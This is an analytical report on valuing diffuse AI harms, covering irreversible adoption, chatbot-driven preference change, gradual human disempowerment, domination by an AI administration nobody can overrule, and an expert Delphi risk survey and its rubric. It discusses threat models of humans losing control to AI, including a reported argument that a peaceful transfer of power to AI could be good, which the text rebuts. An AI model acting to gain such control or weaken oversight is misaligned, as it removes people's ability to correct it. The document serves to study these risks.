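Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines the quasi-option value of waiting as the value that learning adds to it. A ministry that waited but learned nothing would end with 0, because the next period's expected result is −10 and it would not adopt the system then either. Learning raises the expected result of waiting to 5, so the quasi-option value is 5. Waiting can be the better choice even when acting looks worthwhile. If the first gain were 14 instead of 10, acting irreversibly would be worth 4, which is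 positive but less than the 5 from waiting. The welfare sum needs no extra term for this, because the 5 is ordinary expected welfare, but a ministry will overlook it if it forgets that it will know more later.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion for a whole economy. Their example of an irreversible step is introducing language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they turn out to harm learning. In their model, society should adopt such a technology slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. When the possible damage is large, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A social media platform, for instance, might profit from disinformation even if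 it is disastrous for democracy.

That case for waiting assumes that time alone reveals the harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms show up only through real use. The ministry then learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0, the same as acting irreversibly, while acting reversibly is still worth 15. On this assumption, quick adoption can be the more careful policy so long as the ministry can undo it. Gans agrees that there is again a reason for caution if adoption is irreversible, and the best choice may then be partial adoption.

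The value of a trial depends on how likely it is to reveal harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes the case for trials by companies, which can spend a little to learn before they commit. If the ministry irreversibly adopts the system in a tenth of its offices, and this reveals whether the system is good or bad, the expected total is 1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 3 = 4.5. But in Gans's model, the chance of detecting a real harm equals the share of adoption, so a trial in a tenth of the offices would miss it nine times out of ten. After a trial with no sign of trouble, there would still be a 47% chance that the system was bad, and expanding adoption makes sense only if that chance is below 25%.

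Lost expertise combines the difficulties in both models. The loss appears only after years of real use, and by then the staff who could have restored the expertise may have retired. The ministry would do better to make the decision reversible, for example by having caseworkers keep deciding some claims. In the example, this is worth up to 10 units more than waiting, so it could justify considerable extra wage costs.

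### When AI changes what people want

So far, we have measured people's welfare by their own choices. A technology that changes those choices also changes the measure. Suppose that when a man first tried a companion chatbot, he would have wanted $5 to do without it for a month. A year later, he has stopped seeing most of his friends and would want $400. The chatbot is now a great benefit to him if we judge by his present preferences, but it has harmed him if we judge by his earlier ones, because he has lost friends through using it.

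*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation. Someone who learns to love opera from a teacher has not been harmed. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask about meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. The man may want $400 to give up the chatbot and also wish he wanted the chatbot less.

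*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI system can shape its users' preferences, the less their spending and use of time reveal about their welfare. It calls for other evidence, including independent measures of well-being and whether people endorse the change in their preferences on reflection. Endorsement alone is weak evidence, because thorough manipulation would produce it too. In the chatbot survey, regular users valued AI much more than infrequent users did. They may use it more because it helps them, or value it more because they have come to depend on it, and the valuations are consistent with both.

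Someone who thinks welfare consists of good experiences can avoid part of the problem by measuring how the man feels over the year instead of what he would pay. But if the chatbot keeps him cheerful, his isolation counts as an improvement by that measure. A theory that lists friendship among the things that are good for people avoids this result, but someone has to decide what belongs on the list.

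Institutions can also become unable to detect a fall in welfare. At present, if a policy makes people's lives worse, sales drop, workers leave or voters complain. On theoretical grounds, Kulveit and colleagues expect this feedback to break down as AI replaces people. Willingness to pay shows how this could happen. A woman who earns $50,000 might pay $6,000 a year for courts that treat her fairly. If she loses her job and lives on $5,000, she can't offer $6,000, even if she now needs fair courts more than ever. A ministry that measured the loss of fair courts by willingness to pay would then record a smaller loss for her, even if her actual loss had grown.

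This is a fault in the measurement, not in the idea of welfare, because her life goes worse whether or not anyone records it. Collecting several kinds of evidence now, before AI has changed much more, would give later investigators a baseline, but they would still need figures from an honest statistics office to compare with it.

### Could peaceful disempowerment be good?

Relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, is the hardest case for a welfare view. Total welfare may be positive even if the loss of influence is permanent, a possibility that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes.

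The case in favour starts from the difference between a small share and a small amount. Commenting in 2024 on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" can obscure this difference. People might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live very well. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share fell to 1%, they would have ten times as much as now. European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during industrialisation, yet many of their descendants lived longer and more comfortable lives, and nearly everyone else gained.

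More controversially, if some AI systems can feel or have preferences that matter morally, an impartial sum of welfare has to include theirs. Such systems might vastly outnumber people. Each human generation already leaves the world to successors who don't share all its values. On this view, AI systems could be similar successors, and a peaceful transfer of power to them might be one of the best things that ever happened.

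One reply is that the prosperity would not last. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that people are unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control an ever-growing share of real resources. If people's income grows by 3% a year, it will be more than four times as high after 50 years. But if the income of AI-run businesses grows by 6% a year, and their spending pushes up the price of land and energy at the same rate, people will be able to buy only about a quarter as much of either as at the start. The aristocrats' property was safe partly because they lived under laws that other people also needed. It is much less clear why AI systems would keep enforcing human property rights that no longer benefited them.

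Ownership makes a large difference, so defenders can point again to pensions and to shares in AI companies. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* points out that the same work-replacing system can reduce security and bargaining power if a few people own it, and improve many aspects of life if ownership is broad. But people who have permanently lost their influence can't repair the arrangement when it fails.

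The welfare of AI systems is even harder to estimate, because nobody has a good way to choose between, say, a 5% and a 20% chance that they can feel anything. Suppose that an AI civilisation would have ten times as much welfare as humanity if its members could feel. Its expected welfare would be half of humanity's at a 5% chance and twice humanity's at a 20% chance.

This uncertainty supports waiting, because a permanent transfer of power can't be reversed. Future researchers may learn whether AI systems can feel, and a society that has kept control could still share power with them then. Delay could also do harm, since about 60 million people die every year and better AI might lead to treatments that would have saved many of them. However, using AI to find treatments doesn't require anyone to give up control permanently. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, people routinely delegate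 decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives and the rules. Defenders of an early transfer would have to show that its main benefits require giving up control permanently, which seems unlikely for medicine.

Critics can also reject impartiality. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* objects that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, struggle to justify parents' special care for their own children. If parents may put their children first, perhaps people may put humanity first. That would justify some preference for human interests, but probably not every harm to other beings that can suffer.

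The replies about survival and uncertainty are stronger because they are compatible with the welfare view and give reasons to doubt the forecast. They would no longer apply if people were certain to stay safe and comfortable and AI systems were known to be happy. On the welfare view, permanent disempowerment would then be an improvement, and anyone who still thought it a serious loss would have to value human influence for something other than its effect on welfare.

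## Measuring the harm as lost control or lost shared goods

People without influence live at the mercy of others, even if nobody ever mistreats them. That is one reason to value influence apart from its effect on welfare. Another is that people use influence to maintain shared goods, such as the practice of settling disputes in open court. These goods may have value beyond what each person gets from them. On either view, a society can lose something important while everyone's welfare stays the same or rises.

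### Power that nobody uses

A Roman slave with a kind master might choose his own work and go where he likes, but only while his master permits it. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which looks back to ancient Rome, holds that this slave is unfree even if his master never interferes. He suffers domination, which means being subject to a power he cannot control.

Philip Pettit gave domination its best-known modern definition in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other can make (quoted in Sparrow (2023), *Friendly AI will still be our master*). In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains the terms. Interfering with a choice means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it more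 or less at will, so even a wise ruler's power can be arbitrary. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, which people need to flourish in their society.

Suppose two employees criticise the government. The first has an easy-going boss who could legally dismiss her for it. The second has a hostile boss, but the law forbids him to dismiss her for it. On Pettit's view, only the second employee is free to speak, although the first may well have the happier working life.

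No law can remove all of people's power over one another, so Pettit proposes two tests for how much protection is enough. Under his *eyeball test*, people have enough protection from one another when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. His *tough-luck test* applies to decisions by the state. If the government builds a prison near a woman's home, she should have good reason to think that she was unlucky under a system that citizens control as equals, and not that officials targeted her.

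### A kind administration that nobody can overrule

Suppose an AI system runs a country's taxes, benefits and planning. It asks people what they want, and they are healthier and richer than their parents were, but nobody can suspend it or reverse its decisions. On the welfare view, this country is doing well. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to "keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owner were kind.

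Sparrow argues that even a well-designed system with no motive to mistreat people would leave them free only if it were unable to act against their interests. Otherwise, their safety would depend on its motives staying good. He grants that guaranteed benevolence pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But he also thinks it would be dangerous to fix the system's motives forever, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

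Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. One possible reason, suggested by his title, is that many religious people believe God could overrule any of their choices, yet few of them regard this as a misfortune. However, they usually also believe that God is perfectly good by nature, and no engineer can guarantee that about software.

A second country might have the same administration and the same happy lives, but its citizens could dismiss the administration by a vote, though they never do. If both administrations were certain to behave well for ever, the vote would make no difference to anyone's welfare. Someone who still preferred the second country would value control for its own sake, while someone who was indifferent would value it only as insurance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises the question of whether control matters for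 its own sake but doesn't try to settle it. Intuitions about the two countries are weak evidence, because people find it hard to set aside the suspicion that the administration will eventually behave badly. In practice nobody could be certain that it wouldn't, so the welfare view would favour the second country too.

A right to overrule an AI administration protects people only if they can use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares such an administration with a central bank, which also knows more than the politicians who oversee it. Legislators can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's performance, so they could all fail together if an AI system is far more capable than its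 overseers. A parliament that may suspend the administration by a simple majority has little control if it can find out whether pensions would still arrive the next morning only by asking the administration.

The domination view also avoids a problem that comparative accounts of harm face when technology changes who is born. A citizen in 2150 can complain that she lives under a power she can't control, even if she would not otherwise have existed, because her complaint doesn't depend on comparing her situation with an alternative.

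The view may have an unwelcome consequence for people who want to keep control of AI. *The Veto Variable* notes that a human veto over an AI system, usable at any time and for any reason, is itself an arbitrary power. If some AI systems had the kind of standing that makes domination a wrong, anyone holding such a veto would be dominating them.

### Whether domination needs a dominator

Pettit holds that only agents can dominate. The slave has a master and the imagined country has its administration, but if people gradually lose influence to thousands of competing firms, there may be nobody in charge. On his view, those people have not yet suffered domination, however little say they have.

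Whether software can be a dominating agent is also disputed. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that it cannot, because algorithms have no will. They think automated rules could even reduce domination by replacing officials whose decisions vary with their mood. But they accept that a bank's lending software may pass on its creators' will unless customers can challenge its decisions.

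Their argument works better for a fixed formula than for recent AI. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. An AI agent that makes and revises plans might meet this definition, whereas a formula that sets parking fines does not. Pettit adds that an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that an AI system itself exercises power when it affects people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways its makers can't foresee and control. His example is a chatbot trained on a list of vague and sometimes conflicting principles. The company writes the list, but the model does most of the interpreting and so helps determine what its users may do.

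Other philosophers think that social structures can dominate people without any dominating agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces this idea to nineteenth-century labour republicans, who pointed out that a worker with no land or tools could refuse any particular employer but not all of them. On one reading of Marx, the market constrains employers too, since those who don't make what is most profitable go out of business.

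Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, objects to theories that explain domination only by what happens between two people. A mugger has power over his victim for a few minutes, but on her view this is not domination unless it reflects their unequal positions in society. Conversely, a woman may avoid depending on any particular man and still live under sexist norms that she can't change. The people who uphold those norms do not each dominate her, but Gädeke thinks the woman is still dominated.

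In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) asks who the dominator is supposed to be. Gädeke denies that it is the people who maintain the norms. It can't be everyone who benefits from them, because some beneficiaries have no power to affect the woman. Kolodny concludes that Gädeke is really describing social inferiority. He thinks that talk of domination conflates two concerns, protection from invasion and objections to social hierarchy.

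This criticism also casts doubt on the verdict on the kind administration. If the administration is almost certain never to harm anyone, people have little to fear from invasion. Kolodny also holds that only human beings can stand in relations of superiority and inferiority to one another, so software that treated all citizens alike would not make any of them inferior to it. He grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable, but he thinks this complaint is less obvious than the complaint about inferiority. On his view, it would matter a great deal whether a few people secretly controlled the administration.

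In earlier work, Kolodny argued that if domination required only the possibility of interference, it would be everywhere, since any group of neighbours could gang up on someone. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that can interfere now from one that might come to exist. Neighbours with no plan and no expectation of one another's support are not yet an agent. By the same reasoning, an AI model that might one day seize control does not dominate anyone today, although the risk matters. By contrast, a company that could now cut off a trader's only route to her customers may already dominate her.

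Lazar doubts that domination is the right idea. He thinks eliminating every possibility of interference is neither feasible nor desirable, and he agrees with Kolodny that the concept combines different concerns. He would separate a low risk of wrongful interference, equality in social relations, and collective self-determination, meaning people's joint power to shape the terms on which they live together. Collective self-determination fits the case of the thousands of competing firms better than domination does, because people can lose this power without anyone else gaining it.

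Lazar also explains why AI systems without a dominator are less common than they may seem. Nobody can rewrite a language or a system of social norms at will. A platform can shape as many lives, but one person may be able to change it, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he had Facebook's feed altered to spread less polarising political content. The encyclopaedia entry gives the example of warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm can cut, with no human boss to argue with. But their employer chose the algorithm and could presumably turn it off, so even on Pettit's view the workers probably have a dominator.

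Pettit can still recognise an injustice where there is no dominator, such as when a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills redundant. Even if nobody has done anything wrong, the workers have a complaint against the state, because it can remedy their loss and stop others from exploiting their need for money. The disagreement about structural domination is therefore mostly about what to call the loss. It affects a ranking of harms mainly because the two views differ on when domination begins. On Pettit's view, it begins when a firm or system acquires the power to interfere at will, whereas on the structural view it may begin years earlier.

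### Goods that are social in themselves

The welfare view counts a shared good as a sum of benefits to individuals. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued against this view in "Irreducibly Social Goods", an essay in his book *Philosophical Arguments* (1995). The view does fit some shared goods, such as a flood barrier. The barrier protects a whole town at once, but its value is that it keeps each house dry. Each resident has a separate interest in it, and none would need it if their house could be protected another way.

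Taylor thinks a culture is different from a barrier, which is only one way of keeping houses dry. Nobody can be a fair judge in a society that has no idea of a trial, because what a judge says counts as a verdict only when people share certain practices and meanings. Nothing except such a culture could produce fair judges. If fair judging is good, Taylor would say, the culture that makes it possible must be good too, and it belongs to no individual. He also describes goods that depend on a common understanding of their value, such as friendship, which two people do not yet have if each only secretly thinks of the other as a friend.

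Suppose software gives every litigant the same result the courts would have, in a tenth of the time. On Taylor's view, the society may still have lost a good, because its members no longer argue their cases before one another and answer one another's reasons.

The inference from the value of fair judging to the value of the culture behind it is open to doubt. A good thing can depend on something that isn't good, as courage depends on danger. Taylor's argument works only if the shared practice is part of what is valuable, not just a precondition for it. This is plausible for friendship and open trials, where taking part with others is much of the point, but less plausible for an encyclopaedia, which a person can use alone.

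An individualist can accept much of this. Kolodny grants that love and friendship are impossible without other people, but he holds that an objection to a social structure must ultimately be some individual's objection on her own behalf. On this view, if open trials disappear, litigants and citizens bear the loss. It might even be a loss of welfare, if welfare includes taking part in public life. This reply is convincing as long as somebody minds the loss, or has reason to. A retired judge may want open trials to continue after her death, so a loss can matter to someone without making her life go worse.

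The case is harder three generations later, when everyone is content with the software and nobody remembers what a trial was like. Counting a loss then probably requires believing that the practice had impersonal value, meaning value that does not depend on its being good for anyone. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended the general idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined two worlds, one beautiful and one ugly, that nobody would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist.

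But shared practices can also be terrible. Trial by ordeal meant a great deal to those who took part, yet hardly anyone regrets its end. Any list of practices worth preserving needs a test that excludes it, and the obvious test is how the practice affected people. If practices have impersonal value, living people could also be required to keep up a tradition that none of them wants. That value may justify keeping records or training a few people to run a trial, but it is a weak reason to override the interests of the living.

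### What it would take to rank by them

Domination has no unit of measurement, but it seems to be worse when more people are subject to the power, when the power covers more of their decisions, when they have fewer ways to contest it, and when it is harder to take back. The table applies these four factors to four invented AI systems.

| | People subject | Decisions affected | Means of contesting | Chance of reversal |
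|---|---|---|---|---|
| **City permit system** | 200,000 | Parking permits | Appeal to a clerk | High, because the contract is yearly |
| **National administration** | 20 million | Parking permits, benefits, planning and parole | None | Very low, because nobody else can run the services |
| **Video feed** | 1 billion | What people watch and who sees their videos | A complaint form, or leaving | High, because the company can change it in a day |
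| **Prison system** | 40,000 | Work, visits, meals and release | None | Low, because the staff who made these decisions have gone |

The national administration is worse than the city permit system in every column. Its decisions include all of the city system's, so ranking the two doesn't require judging whether parole matters more than parking. The administration still ranks as worse if it makes everyone richer, although the welfare view would then rank it as better.

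The video feed and the prison system are much harder to compare. The feed affects 25,000 times as many people, but the prison system is worse in the other three columns. If we multiply the number of people by how badly each person is affected, the prison system is worse only if a prisoner's subjection is more than 25,000 times as bad as a viewer's. We can't get that ratio from Pettit's theory.

The eyeball test can narrow the gap. Someone who watches videos for fun and can close the app has little reason to fear the company, but a musician who earns her living through the feed has good reason to. If only a million of the billion users are in her position, and we leave out the rest, the necessary figure falls from 25,000 to 25. Ranking the feed by its total number of users would therefore be misleading. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes Lazar's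 remark that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority". This is true of the number of people, but it doesn't show how much authority each of them faces.

People's means of contesting a decision are hard to score because formal powers can be misleading. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes how twelve national parliaments objected in 2012 to a European Union proposal on the right to collective action. The parliaments could only make the European Commission review the proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, so the challenge may look more successful than it was. A better score would be based on what happens when the powerful party wants to refuse. For a committee with fixed seats, RAND's coalition metrics would help show who could still win a vote.

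Pettit's distinctions between kinds of state power would make the column on decisions more precise. A state may be able to stop people from leaving, single out individuals, or choose the rules for everyone. The feed can single out a musician but can't stop her leaving, while the prison system can do both. These distinctions add detail but don't provide weights. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses AI governance on six separate dimensions, so an arrangement's failure on only one is still identifiable. Rankings of domination could likewise report all four columns and leave some pairs unranked.

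The same four questions, slightly adapted, apply to shared goods. We can ask how many people share the good, how much of their lives it makes possible, whether they can still criticise and repair it, and whether anyone could revive it. Replacing open trials with software in all of a country's courts is a greater loss than replacing them only in disputes over small debts, provided the larger change is no easier to criticise or undo.

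Suppose that instant translation leads the 3,000 speakers of a language to raise their children in another one, while reporters in a country of 60 million people stop checking what they print. The language shapes almost everything its speakers do together, and it will be very hard to revive once the last of them dies. Fact-checking is a narrower practice, and a new generation of editors could restore it, but 20,000 times as many people rely on it. Someone who thinks that shared goods matter only to the people who share them has a reason to give fact-checking priority. On the impersonal view, the number of people counts for much less, since a language with 3,000 speakers is not obviously worth a thousandth of one with three million.

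## How risk surveys, incident databases and laws score these harms

Researchers who survey experts about AI risks have to put losses as different as a dying language and careless reporting on one scale, though philosophers may never agree on how to weigh them. Officials who write safety laws have to decide which losses count. The surveys, databases and laws that set precise thresholds mostly leave out damage to public knowledge and human influence, and those that include it rarely specify how much is serious.

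### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares 24 AI risks, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

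For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic", cost-effective protections. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these protections brief, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

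| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI with dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Centralisation of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

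A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an event such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic protections, they rated every risk as less severe on average, but still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. They still put three of the risks in the table above 10%, along with environmental harm and the risk of inequality and unemployment.

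The figure of 18 risks, the first finding in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, is easy to misread because the risks overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The probabilities therefore can't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if each risk had a 10% chance of causing one (1 − 0.9^18). The experts also specialise in AI risks, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

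Two of the 24 risks are especially close to harms without an identifiable victim. In *loss of consensus reality*, personalised AI misinformation undermines people's shared understanding of the facts. In *loss of human agency*, people hand key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions in ways that reduce their control. Neither was among the five most severe risks, so neither averaged more than 3.44. But only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so a risk outside the top five may have scored almost as high. With pragmatic protections, each of the two had a 5–10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

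### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power or data mostly had a median of 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors of the economy.

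Responsibility ratings followed a different pattern. Developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators mostly received medians of 4 or 5, while affected stakeholders received a 2 or 3. The experts could therefore say who should act even on risks with no obvious culprit.

However, the scale combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal influence. A government can score highly for a problem it could fix but did nothing to cause, so the ratings are closer to Young's forward-looking responsibility than to blame. Some experts rejected parts of this approach. One thought that calling regulators responsible for AI risks was like calling judges responsible for crimes. Another argued that makers of solar cells don't have to look after coal miners who lose their jobs, so makers of chatbots don't have to look after call-centre workers. The researchers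 conclude that such disagreements are largely about values and that more data would not resolve them.

### The rubric as a set of exchange rates

Raters assign severity scores using a rubric, a table showing which outcomes of different kinds count as equally bad. Its ten columns cover physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Here are four of the columns at the three highest severity levels, slightly shortened.

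| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3, substantial** | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of institutions | Targeted harassment, or incitement to violence |
| **4, severe** | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Mass radicalisation or nationwide disinformation |
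| **5, catastrophic** | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Global breakdown of truth and trust |

Taken literally, the scale makes one death as bad as systematic voter suppression, and an accident that kills 100 people as bad as an authoritarian takeover. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across columns. For instance, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of one million.

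The rubric's implied dollar value for a death also changes from level to level. It is about $1 million at both ends of level 3, $10,000 at the top of level 4 (where the thresholds are a million deaths and $10 billion), and $100,000 at the bottom of level 5. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The researchers probably did not intend these values, since each level covers a wide range, but a rater who follows the rubric has to give the same score to everything within a level.

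The column for financial loss also has a gap. People who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but kept $10 billion as the upper limit of level 4, so a loss of $50 billion has no level, and one expert asked where to put it.

Averaging the scores causes another problem because it treats every step between levels as equally large. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people, while another is equally likely to kill no one or two million. Both have an average severity of 3, but the first has 50 expected deaths and the second has a million. The study also gives separate figures for the chance of catastrophe, which partly correct for this and produce a slightly different ranking.

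MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts had to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk that reaches level 3 for all ten types therefore scores no higher than one that reaches it for a single type. This rule suits an explosion better than the decay of an institution, which may do moderate damage in many areas.

No column in the rubric covers public knowledge or human agency as such. The breakdown of truth and trust appears only at the top of the column for toxic content, whose lower levels describe offensive, false or threatening material. That column doesn't fit cases where programmers stop answering one another's questions in public or scientists all study the same few topics, because nobody has posted anything toxic. The pricing software that takes one cent from each of a billion purchases is easy to score, because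 the $10 million total puts it at level 3 even though no shopper notices the loss. The rubric can therefore score harm to victims whom nobody can name if their losses add up to money or deaths, but it has much more trouble with harm to shared goods.

### What the experts counted

The rubric has no column for lost agency, so some experts converted it into harms that the rubric does cover. One wrote that by 2025 "agency-eroding uses" of AI had already caused losses of more than $10,000, which ruled out the lowest level. Another thought that daily dependence on AI for emotional support could lead to more suicides. These may be real effects of losing agency, but they are not the loss itself. A country whose people were rich and safe but decided nothing would score very low for deaths and financial losses, and perhaps for damage to democratic norms if it still held elections.

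The expert who mentioned $10,000 also put the chance of a catastrophe under business as usual at 10%, citing gradual disempowerment and one set of values becoming permanently entrenched. So at least one expert considered the larger loss despite the missing column. Others may have read the question more narrowly. If so, the experts' average combines answers to different questions.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also grades losses of control over AI by economic damage. Its mildest grade, deviation, covers events below an economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to identify national-level events. Such a threshold is reasonable for an emergency agency, which has to decide when to respond, but economic damage is a poor measure of how much control people have lost, because a system that nobody can overrule may also be very profitable.

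The Delphi researchers recognised a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks. They told experts to adapt the human rights column, but this confused the experts. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main figures but kept loss of human agency in.

Another expert asked which baseline to choose, giving the example of the statistical formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert wondered whether to count all the resulting deaths or compare them with deaths under the most plausible alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. If the formula led to 120 deaths over five years and the alternative would have led to 90, counting every death would give level 4, but counting only the additional 30 would give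 level 3.

The choice matters even more for public knowledge. When rating loss of consensus reality, one expert cited the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements about covid, although most of that harm would probably have happened without AI. An expert on false information argued that people were already so badly informed that AI could not make things much worse. The two might agree about what AI has changed and still give very different scores.

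Experts also disagreed about whether to count gross or net harm. One pointed out that if 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year lose a year's work, the $10 million loss is "substantial" even if everyone else enjoys cheap digital art. If the same happens to a million software engineers on $100,000, the $100 billion loss is catastrophic even in a flourishing economy. A net measure might cancel that out with the estimated $172 billion a year that American users gain from chatbots. Gross harm is more useful for identifying who needs help, and net harm for deciding whether a technology is worth having. But a ranking that uses gross harm for unemployment and net harm for misinformation would be misleading.

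### Severity compared with concern

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also asked experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but 8th by concern.

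This may be because different people answered. Only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, but anyone could choose it as a concern, and non-specialists may have chosen whatever was in the news. The researchers also suggest that experts were worried about things the rubric doesn't fully capture.

Some of the experts' comments support the second explanation. One chose overreliance because it develops silently, reinforces itself and is very hard to reverse. This expert deliberately left out more likely risks, such as data leaks, that people could probably bring under control. Another chose loss of human agency because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within five years, even if the outcomes come later.

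The severity scores can hardly reflect either reason. Apart from the environmental column and the phrase "authoritarian lock-in", the rubric hardly accounts for whether damage can be undone, and it excludes harm after 2030. If a benefits agency stops training caseworkers now and its last experienced staff retire in 2035, the resulting loss of expertise adds nothing to the score. The comments are selected excerpts, so they don't show how many experts thought this way, but they show that a harm can score low on severity even when there is good reason to worry about it.

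### Whether named victims attract more concern

A popular explanation for the neglect of diffuse harms is the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to help one known person more readily than a larger number of unknown ones. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and invited them to donate some of it to a charity working on hunger in Africa. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

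Later evidence for the identifiable victim effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley's 2016 review found an average correlation of only 0.05 between having an identified victim and helping. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated two of the original experiments with 1,004 participants and found no effect. The effect may still occur in some circumstances, but it is not safe to assume that harms without named victims score low because people feel less sympathy. Donating to a charity is also very different from rating a risk. In the Delphi study, about a fifth of the experts chose loss of consensus reality as a top concern, even though it has no obvious individual victim.

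A single known case can still change a score through the rubric. When rating competition between AI developers, one expert cited a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The expert gave the "minor" level no points because the rubric allows no deaths at that level. One confirmed death rules out the two lowest levels regardless of how much sympathy a rater feels, but nobody can confirm a death from the narrowing of science.

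### What incident databases can record

Identified victims also help journalists and researchers establish that a harm took place. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out a framework for recording cases of AI harm. The Delphi researchers used it in designing their rubric. Researchers applying the framework look for an AI system, an entity that suffered harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Intangible harms count, including damage to democratic norms. For accumulative harm, the direct link is a bigger obstacle than intangibility, because when a reader fails to find an answer, nobody can trace that failure to one programmer's private chat.

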